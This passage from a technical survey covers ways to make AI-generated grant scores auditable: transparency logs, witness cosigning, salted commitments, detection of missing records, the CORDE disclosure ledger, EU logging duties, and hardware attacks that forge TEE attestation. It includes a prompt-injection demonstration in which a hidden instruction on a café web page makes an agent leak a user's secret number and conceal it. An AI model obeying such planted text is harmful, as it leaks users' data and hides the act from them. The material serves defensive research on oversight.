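Batching gives the operator time to cheat, because until an outsider has received the root, the operator can drop or replace records and recompute everything. Racioppi acknowledges this and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. A batch root also doesn't show how many records it covers, so the agency could include five scores for one proposal and disclose only the lowest. The agency should state the batch size in the log entry and let an auditor read the whole batch.

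The agency could also run its own log, which no longer requires much equipment. Older certificate logs compute proofs on request, and Cloudflare says they need databases of 5 to 10 terabytes. Newer designs store the tree as small fixed files, called tiles, from which the reader's software assembles the proofs. Cox calculates that the software must download about 24 kilobytes of tiles for a proof from a log of 100 million entries. With his more compact storage method, the hashes for a million records would take about 34 megabytes. According to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, the Go programming language already uses such a log for its software packages, and Google's Pixel phones use one for their firmware.

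Making a log independent is harder than storing it. An agency that runs its own log can change a score and rebuild the entire tree without being detected, unless outsiders have kept earlier checkpoints.

A blockchain anchor addresses this by recording a batch root in a transaction on a public blockchain, which the agency cannot rewrite. The fee and delay depend on the blockchain. Laurie objected in 2014 that Bitcoin-based schemes waste energy and still require trust in whoever establishes the consensus. He was arguing for his own system, and some later blockchains use far less energy. The more lasting drawback is that the anchor contains only a digest, so the agency still has to store the records and proofs, and nobody can inspect the batch from the blockchain alone.

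The last option is a trusted timestamp without a log. In the European Union, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity, which could help in a dispute. But a timestamp authority publishes nothing, so the agency could still hide other scores for the same proposal. Laurie noted that nobody would need to trust such an authority if it logged every timestamp it issued.

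| Method | Delay | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per answer in Rekor | A few seconds | Every entry and its signer | Reveals how many answers there were, and when |
| One root per batch | Until the batch closes | One digest per batch | The operator can change records before then |
| The agency's own log | Chosen by the agency | Whatever the agency publishes | The agency can rebuild the log |
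| Blockchain anchor | Depends on the blockchain | One digest per batch | The records must be stored elsewhere |
| Trusted timestamp | One request to the authority | Nothing | Other records can stay hidden |

For a few thousand proposals, the agency can record each answer as a separate entry in a log that someone else runs, along with a timestamp. A chat service with millions of users would probably need to record answers in batches. Laurie warned that a log is useful only while somebody can still monitor it, and few people could monitor a log with an entry for every chatbot reply.

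### Privacy and deletion

Putting Bicakci's whole bundle in a public log would publish a rejected applicant's assessment, including the weaknesses the model found. Birkholz and colleagues let issuers sign a digest of sensitive content instead of the content itself, and let logs keep only digests.

As with a secret rubric, a digest hides a score only if nobody can guess the text behind it. Suppose the log contains the digest of "Proposal 2291: 62". There are only 101 possible scores, so a competitor who knows the format and the proposal number can hash all 101 versions in well under a second and see which one matches. Long written justifications would be much harder to guess, but even the digest of a 40-page proposal lets anyone with a leaked copy confirm that the applicant submitted it.

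This problem arises with the records of database access in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026). The paper's SCITT statements give the types of protected data and the number of values, but never the values themselves. They include a digest of each query instead of its text, because the text might contain protected data. That is adequate for long, unusual queries, but an outsider could guess a query such as a search for one person's name and check the guess against the digest.

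The solution is the same as for the rubric, a random value added before hashing. The result is called a salted commitment:

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here *m* is the hidden text and *r* is the salt, for example 32 random bytes. The agency logs only *C*. To prove which text it used to compute *C*, the agency reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *C*. The agency cannot substitute another score later, because it would need to find a second pair with the same digest.

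Every record needs its own salt. If the agency used one salt for the whole funding round, each applicant who received it could work out everyone else's score. Fields that the agency may need to disclose separately also need separate salts, so that an auditor could check the model digest without seeing the score.

The signature can undo this protection. A Rekor entry for a signed file contains the signature as well as the digest. If the signed text is short and has no salt, an outsider can try each possible score against the signature until one verifies. The agency therefore has to add the salt to the record before signing it.

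Salting does not hide when entries appeared or who issued them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with the storage systems around it may learn the order in which an organisation produced and signed its files. Giving each proposal a fixed subject code would let the applicant find every logged score for it, but would also show outsiders how often the agency had scored that proposal. A random code that only the agency and the applicant know reduces this problem.

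Deletion is harder, because an append-only log cannot remove entries. Under the EU's data protection law, people can sometimes require an organisation to erase their data. The agency should therefore keep names, scores and proposals out of the log, and store the records and salts in an ordinary database. Once it deletes a record and every copy of its salt, nobody can connect the remaining digest to the applicant by guessing, although the law may still treat that digest as personal data.

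Deletion also destroys evidence. If the agency erases the record and salt before an appeal, the log entry shows only that the agency once signed something. The agency should set the deletion date after the last possible appeal and publish it in advance. It should also give the applicant the signed record, the salt and the log receipt along with her score, so that she can prove what was logged without the agency's help.

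## Detecting a dishonest log and missing records

The applicant's log receipt proves that the log operator signed a root covering her record. But the operator could be showing someone else a different log, or the agency could have scored her proposal several times and logged only one result. An operator who shows two versions of the log has to sign both, so anyone who obtains both signatures can prove the fraud. Unlogged results need a different defence because the operator never signed anything that covers them.

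### Split views and rollback

Suppose the model gave the proposal 72 points and an official changed the score to 62 before signing. An auditor plans to rerun a sample of proposals through the escrowed model and compare the results with the log. If the log operator is helping the agency, it can create a split view by keeping two trees that are identical through entry 2,290. Entry 2,291 shows a score of 62 in the applicant's tree and 72 in the auditor's. The operator signs checkpoints for both trees. Each reader's inclusion proof is valid, and so is every later consistency proof within the same tree.

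The operator can never merge the two trees, because no consistency proof connects a checkpoint from one to a checkpoint from the other. It has to keep track of which tree each reader sees for as long as the log runs. If the applicant and the auditor compare checkpoints for the same number of entries, they will find that the operator signed two different roots.

In a rollback, the operator presents an old checkpoint as the current one. Suppose the agency logs the 62 on Monday and a correction to 72 on Friday. If the panel receives Monday's checkpoint the following week, every entry the checkpoint covers is genuine, but the correction is missing. Comparing roots does not expose this, because both checkpoints belong to the same history. The panel has to check how old the checkpoint is.

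It is easy to forget to check that a checkpoint is recent. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes adding a transparency log to a directory of encryption keys. In his first version, the operator could hide recent entries from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint. He fixed this with 15 lines of code that check the time on other parties' signatures. His log also publishes a new checkpoint every day, even without new entries, so the operator cannot claim that a checkpoint is old because nothing was added.

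### Gossip and witnesses

Readers can detect a split view by exchanging checkpoints, which is called gossip. But the applicant and the auditor may not know of each other, and by the time they compare checkpoints the panel may already have used the score. Sigsum, a project that runs logs for signatures, therefore builds the comparison into the log. Independent witnesses compare checkpoints before readers rely on them:

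1. The operator sends a witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that this witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof. If the new tree changes or omits an old entry, the witness refuses to sign.
3. Otherwise, the witness signs the checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one.
4. The operator attaches the witnesses' signatures, called cosignatures. The applicant's software counts the valid ones before it trusts an inclusion proof, as the specification *tlog cosignature* describes.

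A witness stores only one checkpoint per log, so it takes few resources to run. Valsorda found that collecting the cosignatures added less than a second. The first cosignature from a new witness is weaker evidence, because the witness had no earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

Witnesses do not read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Similarly, if the agency logs a false score of 62 and shows everyone the same entry, every witness will sign.

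### How many witnesses a reader should require

Suppose there are *N* witnesses. The applicant's software requires cosignatures from *k* of them, and the auditor's software requires *q*. An honest witness signs checkpoints from only one of two conflicting trees. If both readers accept their checkpoints, at least *k* + *q* − *N* witnesses must have signed in both trees, and all of those are dishonest or compromised. A split view therefore needs *m* such witnesses, where

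m ≥ k + q − N

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the operator does not need to corrupt any witness.

| Witnesses (N) | Applicant requires (k) | Auditor requires (q) | Compromised witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 12 | 5 |

A low threshold is dangerous, as the second row shows, because the operator can show one tree to three witnesses and another tree to three others, and both readers will be satisfied. Valsorda therefore notes that a rule of three out of ten is safe only if monitors regularly receive cosignatures from at least eight.

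Requiring signatures from a simple majority of witnesses can also give too little protection. Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring 8 of 15 witness devices for users of a Sigsum log. Niels Möller pointed out that, if monitors followed the same rule, an attacker who controlled the log would need to compromise only one device to get two conflicting trees accepted. Seven honest devices would sign each tree, and the compromised device would sign both, giving each tree eight signatures. Möller still thought the rule was a reasonable start, because the most likely attack was through the devices' software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. Dahlberg replied that the rule was meant for users and that monitors should behave differently.

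The table supports that division. An applicant's software should keep working when a few witnesses are offline, so a moderate *k* suits it. An auditor can require more cosignatures and investigate when some are missing.

The arithmetic also holds only if the witnesses are independent of the operator. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs the log for his key directory. The default rule requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys itself. Geomys could therefore have Google's witness sign one tree and Mullvad's sign the other, and sign both with its own. Valsorda writes that the protection holds unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, but here one colluding witness is enough to defeat it. This matters little in a demonstration, but an agency should not count its own witness towards the quorum.

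*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes an experimental protocol that grades records of AI decisions at one of three levels, the highest of which explicitly requires an independent witness. A record at the Core level has the right fields and matching hashes, which a forger could also produce. At the Authenticated level, it also has a signature from a key that the verifier accepts as the producer's. At the Witnessed level, the independent witness has also signed the number and digest of the latest record in the chain, the chain's length and the time.

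The witness counts as independent only if its identity and key both differ from the producer's and the verifier's own rules accept it. Different keys alone are not enough, because one party can hold several. If the verifier lacks the information for a check, the record stays at the lower level. Even the highest level shows only that nobody has truncated the chain before the point the witness signed, not that the records are true or that every event has a record.

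### Witness networks in 2026

An agency can now get witnesses for its log without recruiting them itself. The Witness Network brings together public witnesses and maintains open lists of logs, which the witnesses use to update their settings automatically. Valsorda added his log by submitting a short text entry.

Most of these witnesses are not yet meant for serious use. According to Transparency.dev, in April 2026 Google's TrustFabric team was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing a production one. IPng Networks, a small network operator, offers a staging witness and a testing witness, with support for the testing witness until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness runs the latest development software, may well encounter bugs, and does not page anyone when it fails.

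The 15 devices that Dahlberg and Möller discussed are ArmoredWitnesses, small machines with open hardware and software, hosted by volunteers around the world. Because TrustFabric is responsible for all of them, Transparency.dev counts them as one "reputational unit" and calls for more independent operators. When Sigstore launched Rekor v2 in 2025, it said it would add witnessing soon.

For a funding round, an agency could combine several public witnesses with organisations that have their own reasons to watch the agency, such as a university association and the national audit office. Each would need only a small server.

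### Entries that nobody reads

A log can be consistent and still contain a false entry that nobody notices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes such a case. Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the address 1.1.1.1 to look up websites' network addresses. From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held a matching private key and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple's, Mozilla's and Google's did not.

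Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs. It issued the first on 18 February 2024, but public discussion started only on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. Cloudflare itself runs a monitor that warns its customers about certificates they did not order. It gave three reasons for missing these:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that cover a network address.
- It had not filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them.
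- Because of the noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

Cloudflare staff then misjudged two outside reports, on 2 and 3 September, before responding to a third on a public mailing list. Fina revoked the last three of the twelve certificates on 4 September. It said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence of misuse.

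Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not require evidence that a certificate is in a log. If Fina had not logged the certificates, those programs would still have accepted them, and there would have been no log entry to find.

The agency therefore needs to decide who will read its log, what they should look for, and who must act on a warning. Warning signs include a second score for the same proposal, a signature from an unknown key, and a record logged after its session ended. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people often do only some of these checks but believe they have verified everything.

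An applicant can look for her own entries if she knows which code the agency uses for her proposal. With random codes, the agency could log a second score under a second code, and she would never find it. Valsorda's directory uses a verifiable random function (VRF) to avoid a similar problem. A VRF is like a hash function that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone with the public key can check that a result is the only correct one for a given input. If the agency had to derive the code from the proposal number with a VRF, it could not pass off a score under another code as hers. Outsiders still could not work out the codes by trying every proposal number.

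She would have to download the whole log to search it. Valsorda and others are developing a verifiable index that would make this unnecessary. He expected it to be ready by the end of 2026.

### Why a hash chain does not reveal a missing record

A hash chain of records, like Guan's chain of chunks, exposes deletions from the middle. If the agency deletes record 3, the hash it computed for record 4 no longer matches the remaining records. But if the agency scores a proposal and never writes a record, the next record links to the previous one, and the chain is the same as if the scoring had not happened. A Merkle tree also can't reveal a record that was never written.

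The agency could also delete the newest records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Doğru points out that this can be detected only with a number from outside the file, such as an earlier count. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) built a system that records what AI agents do. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, they add that every record in a set can verify even when other records are missing. Each export should therefore state what period it covers and whether it is complete, and "unknown" should count as incomplete. They admit that their own software once got this wrong.

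### Numbering and saving records

The simplest way to detect missing records is to number every record and reject any log with a gap. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records whether a policy allowed each AI request. When the prototype restarts, it checks that the record numbers run from 0 to *N* − 1 without a gap. This check detects a record lost from the middle of the log, but not an event that never got a number.

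Some records are lost by accident. If a program releases an answer first and saves the record in the background, a crash before the save finishes loses the record of an answer that somebody has already received. Beshane's prototype can therefore wait for the operating system to confirm that the record is on disk. It then returns a signed acknowledgement that shows whether the record was confirmed on disk.

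On an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers, the prototype took a median of 0.14 milliseconds per request when it kept the record only in temporary memory, and 16 milliseconds when it waited for the disk. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Adding workers did not help, because the prototype had to number the records one at a time. Waiting for the disk on a single machine would be too slow for a busy chatbot, but the delay would hardly matter to a funding agency.

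Beshane concedes that, without an outside witness, the signer can drop saved records it has not yet included in a signed batch, or show different histories to different people.

### Logging the attempt before the outcome

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, addresses selective recording. The draft refers to an incident in January 2026, when xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while the company claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders could not check how often it had refused. Kamimura requires a system to record an attempt before any safety check begins. Each attempt must later get exactly one outcome, which is a refusal, a generated answer or an error:

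|attempts| = |refusals| + |answers| + |errors|

The auditor has to match each outcome to its attempt, because the total numbers of attempts and outcomes would still be equal if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. An attempt without an outcome may just be waiting for a human reviewer. The log operator does not enforce the rule that each attempt should have exactly one outcome.

In the funding case, the agency would have to log each run before it knew the score. If it ran the model five times, the log would contain five attempts, and the auditor could ask for all five outcomes. This works only if the attempts reach the log promptly. Kamimura's basic deployment sends records to the log once a day, so the agency could see all five scores before deciding which attempts to submit. The stricter deployments are better suited to a dispute because they log within minutes or seconds.

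The draft cannot detect an attempt that the system never logs. Kamimura leaves that to other mechanisms such as attestation.

### A second account from the data source

Doğru's draft compares two sets of records from different components. A gateway between an AI agent and a database signs a record of each access, and the database keeps its own counters. The auditor takes the counters at the start and end of a period and checks whether the gateway has a record for every table whose counter rose. Each item gets one of five results:

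| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched | Both sides have evidence for the same table |
| Observed without receipt | The database counted activity, but the gateway has no record |
| Receipted without observation | The gateway has a record, but the database counted nothing |
| Excluded | A published rule removed the item from the comparison |
| Indeterminate | The evidence does not settle the matter |

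If the agency's agent looked up an applicant's earlier grants without going through the gateway, the second result would reveal it.

One request can cause many database operations, so Doğru matches tables rather than individual queries. As a result, one recorded lookup can account for any number of unrecorded lookups in the same table during the period. Differences between clocks also cause errors. In one measured case, a three-second difference moved a record outside the period and made an ordinary access look like a bypass. The draft now treats such cases as indeterminate unless the operator has declared how far the clocks may differ.

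The main weakness is that the same organisation often runs both components. It can suppress the counters, although the whole period is invalid if a counter falls. It also writes the exclusion rules, but the auditor can see them. For model runs, the agency could ask its cloud company for usage figures, which its own staff do not control.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
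| Numbered records | Gaps in the sequence | Events that never got a number |
| Saving before acknowledging | Nothing by itself; prevents loss in a crash | Deliberate omission |
| One outcome per attempt | Logged attempts with missing or extra outcomes | Attempts that were never logged |
| Second account | Activity that bypassed the recorder | Activity that both accounts omit |

### CORDE: logging before release

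A TEE can close part of this gap by releasing the data only once the log entry exists. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a system, CORDE, for AI agents that run in a TEE but sometimes have to send information outside, for example to a search engine. Providers may also need some information for safety monitoring, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits that information to predefined signals.

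CORDE keeps a user's data confined unless the program first declares it. A declaration contains the exact data, the recipient and the reason. Each disclosure takes three steps:

1. The program in the TEE sends the declaration to a ledger, which runs in a separate TEE.
2. The ledger adds the declaration permanently and confirms this.
3. The program sends the data to the declared recipient. Without the confirmation, it sends nothing.

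In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave the agent a secret reference number and told it not to share the number. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so, and the agent obeyed. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the declaration contained the number and the address. CORDE let the user discover the leak but did not prevent it.

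Attesting both TEEs would not be enough. The provider could start two ledgers with identical software, send declarations to one and show the user the other, empty one. Both ledgers would pass attestation because their measurements are the same.

CORDE prevents this split view by having each ledger create its own key pair inside its TEE when it starts. The private key never leaves the TEE. Before the user sends anything, her software attests the agent's TEE and requests the public key of its ledger. That key stays fixed while the agent's program runs. When she later reads her declarations, her software accepts only answers that trace back to the same key. The second ledger has a different key, so her software rejects its answers.

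The user's software also checks for missing declarations. It sends a fresh nonce, and the ledger signs it together with *n*, the number of her latest declaration. Her software then requires every declaration from 1 to *n*. Saved conversations have the same protection, because the ledger releases their decryption key only to a program with the right measurement and the same ledger key. Otherwise, the provider could load an old conversation into another program that used a different ledger.

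Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 and the model Qwen3-32B. They ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify.

| Measurement | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s (0.44% more) |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Mean tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
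| Time per declaration | – | 43 ms |

All 13,402 tool requests that the outside servers received matched declarations one to one, including their arguments. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the corresponding requests did not go out. In a separate test, a three-machine ledger handled about 880 declarations a second, a rate they estimate would support 7,300 AppWorld tasks at once.

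The 0.44% figure comes from one run of each set-up, but it is consistent with the separately measured declaration time of 0.8 seconds per task. The percentage is small partly because the tasks are slow. If an agent made one tool call and finished in a second, the declaration would take about 4% of the time.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The TEE hardware protects both programs, and the operator cannot copy or rewind the ledger's running state.
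- Somebody trustworthy has reviewed the code behind both measurements. An automatic checker covers much of the agent's code, but the software that runs the model is trusted not to send data out.
- Users have the correct measurements and ledger key. Shiina and colleagues leave the publication of these values out of scope and suggest a separate transparency log for it.
- The provider avoids cheating that users could detect. It could still declare data in a disguised form or destroy the ledger, and users could not easily distinguish destruction from an accidental crash.

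CORDE's ledger relies on hardware instead of witnesses. If someone breaks the TEE, the ledger's signatures can no longer be trusted, whereas witnesses outside the agency would still hold their checkpoints. The agency could use both by publishing the ledger's key in a witnessed log.

The design suits the funding case quite well. If the applicant uploads her proposal to such a system, the agency is the provider, and any score it receives is a disclosure of her data. If the agency received scores from five runs, she could read five declarations. But reviewers also need to read the proposal, and once they have a copy, the agency can run any model on it elsewhere, though it could not present the result as an attested score.

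### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

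These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and school admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list does not mention research grants, so the funding agency may not have these duties.

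The Act does not require signatures, hash chains, a public log or an outside witness for the logs. Authorities can request the logs, but a provider can comply while holding the only copy. Kamimura goes further and suggests that regulated systems add entries to a log within minutes, check continuously for missing outcomes and store records for at least two years. Beshane cautions that logging can support the human oversight that Article 14 requires but does not satisfy that duty by itself.

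## When the hardware signs a false report

Every hardware check described so far relies on a key that a chip maker vouches for. Bicakci acknowledges that his evidence is only as strong as the trust placed in the vendor's attestation system. If someone can make that system sign a false report, the applicant's software will accept it, even though the protected program it describes never ran.

Suppose the agency can forge an attestation report. It produces one with the published measurement, the applicant's nonce and the digest of a public key. The matching private key is on an ordinary server, which runs any model, or none, and signs a record with a score of 62. The certificate chain leads to the chip maker, the firmware looks current, and the key in the report matches the signature on the record. The log accepts the record and the witnesses cosign, because none of them can check what the server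 ran. A forger can also obtain secrets, such as the decryption key for a model's weights, from a key service that releases them to any approved program.

Xie and colleagues proved a security bound for their router that includes a term for forged reports, which they assume is negligible. Six attacks published since September 2025 show that it is not negligible when the attacker has the right access. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module, and today's cloud servers use DDR5.

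| Attack | Effect | Access needed | Cost | Fix status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025): Intel SGX, DDR4 | Steals the key that signs attestation reports | Physical | Under $1,000 | None planned |
| Battering RAM (2025): Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Reads and changes SGX memory; falsifies AMD reports | Physical | Under $50 | No easy fix; a mode on newer Intel processors helps |
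| TEE.fail (2025): Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Steals Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | None for current processors |
| Fabricked (2026): AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes protected memory; forges reports | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | No special equipment | Firmware updates (CVE-2025-54510) |
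| DDRop (2026): Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | On TDX, reads and changes memory and forges reports; less effect on AMD | One brief visit, plus control of the hypervisor and firmware | $159 in parts | No simple software fix |
| Mior (2026): AMD SEV-SNP | Reads and changes protected memory; forges reports | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | No special equipment | Partly released; platform firmware due in December |

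### Why cheap hardware is enough

A TEE encrypts its memory so that someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory modules sees only scrambled data. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise when a value repeats. The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot detect when the data it reads back is an old version.

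Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not have these weaknesses. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes. Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, since they would require redesigning the encryption engine inside the processor.

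WireTap, one of the two attacks on DDR4, only observed memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers built their equipment from second-hand electronics. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that a key stolen this way lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The other attack, Battering RAM, also interfered with the memory, and Keysight (2025) reports that it could falsify attestation on AMD machines. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that the attack leaves no trace.

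TEE.fail extended passive listening to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with parts that a hobbyist can buy. They took a key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", so checking Intel's list would have revealed no problem. The key let them sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted without using a TEE. *πCreds* (2026) states that this kind of key theft "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

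In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small board that makes the processor accept old data as new. On Intel TDX, the attacker starts their own virtual machine, running any software, and replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved program. The processor then signs a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attacker does not need to steal a key. The parts cost $159 per device when someone builds ten, excluding labour and research. Installing the board takes minutes, and everything after that happens in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, which an administrator might notice, whereas DDRop runs at full speed.

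### GPU work outside the TEE

In the attack that matters most for AI outputs, Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX reports against dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. Without breaking a GPU, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a tool for hosting code notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

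NVIDIA's report was genuine and correctly described a real GPU, but a GPU's report does not identify the model or the answer. The measured program on the main processor connects the GPU to both by checking the GPU and tying its report to the processor's. Someone who can forge the processor's report can claim that the measured program is running and attach any GPU's report.

In the funding case, the agency could claim to run a large model on an H100, run a small one on an old graphics card instead, and attach a report from an H100 that it rents elsewhere. The applicant would see evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA, but the agency would need only one stolen Intel key to deceive them.

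The researchers' result on AMD is less dramatic but just as damaging to answer records. They extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A program in a TEE uses the same kind of key to sign each answer. If the agency extracted that key, the attestation report would still be genuine and contain the right measurement and key, but the agency could sign a score of 62 for a proposal that the model had given 72.

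### Attacks through the motherboard's firmware

Fabricked and Mior work without opening the server. Both attack an AMD machine as it starts up, when the security processor fills in a table that controls who may access each page of memory. The motherboard's firmware (the BIOS or UEFI) helps configure the connections over which the security processor writes this table. According to XCA, the project site of the ETH Zurich researchers who found the attacks, AMD tells customers not to trust this firmware, yet the firmware can redirect the security processor's data.

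*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, showed that malicious firmware could leave the table incorrectly filled in while the machine reported a successful start. The host could then turn on debugging in a running virtual machine or forge its attestation report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host can enable debugging after the attestation, so even a verifier that checked the debug setting in the report, as it should, would have seen that debugging was off.

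Mior reaches the same result through a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers ran it on one Zen 5 processor. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it also needs a device such as a graphics card, which servers that run language models typically have.

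### Outside whose threat model?

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which list the attackers a product should withstand. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper, which had already said that the memory encryption they target offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. Intel therefore does not plan to issue a CVE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

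Intel and AMD exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models, and they disclosed this limit before the attacks appeared. The exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud machines and worries about hackers and other customers, since the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the memory modules. It is inadequate for an applicant who wants evidence against a funding agency that owns the server. She most needs protection from the agency's own staff, who can enter the server room whenever they like.

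Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services that accept any machine that passes attestation, regardless of who runs it or where. Those services use TEEs so that users do not have to trust the operator, but TEE vendors assume that an operator with physical access is trustworthy.

Renting a virtual machine from a cloud company makes these attacks considerably harder for the agency. The agency has a motive to change a score, but its staff cannot reach the memory modules or replace the motherboard's firmware. All six attacks would then need help from someone with control of the cloud company's machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that this could still happen through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel a company to give access. For a contested grant, though, a bribed technician is much less likely than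 an agency official with a key to the server room.

The vendors cannot give this answer to Fabricked and Mior, because AMD's threat model includes a malicious hypervisor and malicious firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* acknowledges the flaw behind Fabricked and rates its severity as medium, at 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower partly because the attacker needs administrative privileges. A server's operator already has those privileges, so the score understates the danger to anyone who uses attestation to check the operator.

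A vendor may still fix an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD was able to address the problem in firmware, and released mitigations from December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. But Intel has indicated that a microcode update is impossible for the memory encryption engine.

### Updates, revocation and stronger memory modes

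Firmware updates work well against Fabricked. For the EPYC 7003 series, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the update to 15 December 2025 and lists a minimum firmware value that verifiers can require. An operator who skipped the update cannot fake this value.

The update does not stop Mior. AMD dates its security firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026 and plans to deliver the platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers must then wait for their server maker to release a BIOS update, so a verifier that required the full fix today would reject many uncompromised machines.

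Revocation lets verifiers reject reports signed with a stolen key. But someone has to tell the vendor about the theft first, and an agency that has taken the key from its own server will not do so. Sakurai adds that the vendor may take time to act even after it has been told.

Stronger memory modes stop some of the attacks. Intel says its cryptographic integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It would not help against TEE.fail, which reads the memory without changing it. AMD's ciphertext hiding prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but TEE.fail still worked because the researchers read the data from the memory bus, and Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding enabled.

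DDRop shows most clearly why these modes protect cloud customers better than the applicant. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The cryptographic integrity mode blocked this attack, but they could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. A dishonest agency would start the scoring machine itself, so it could forge that machine's measurement even in this mode.

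### Proof of where a machine stands

If physical access is the problem, a verifier can ask for evidence that the machine is somewhere the agency cannot reach. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier that each processor has:

1. The organisation that runs the data centre checks evidence signed by the chip maker, reads the processor's identifier from it and signs a certificate for that identifier.
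2. The verifier carries out the usual attestation.
3. It checks the organisation's certificate and requires the identifier in it to match the one in the attestation evidence.

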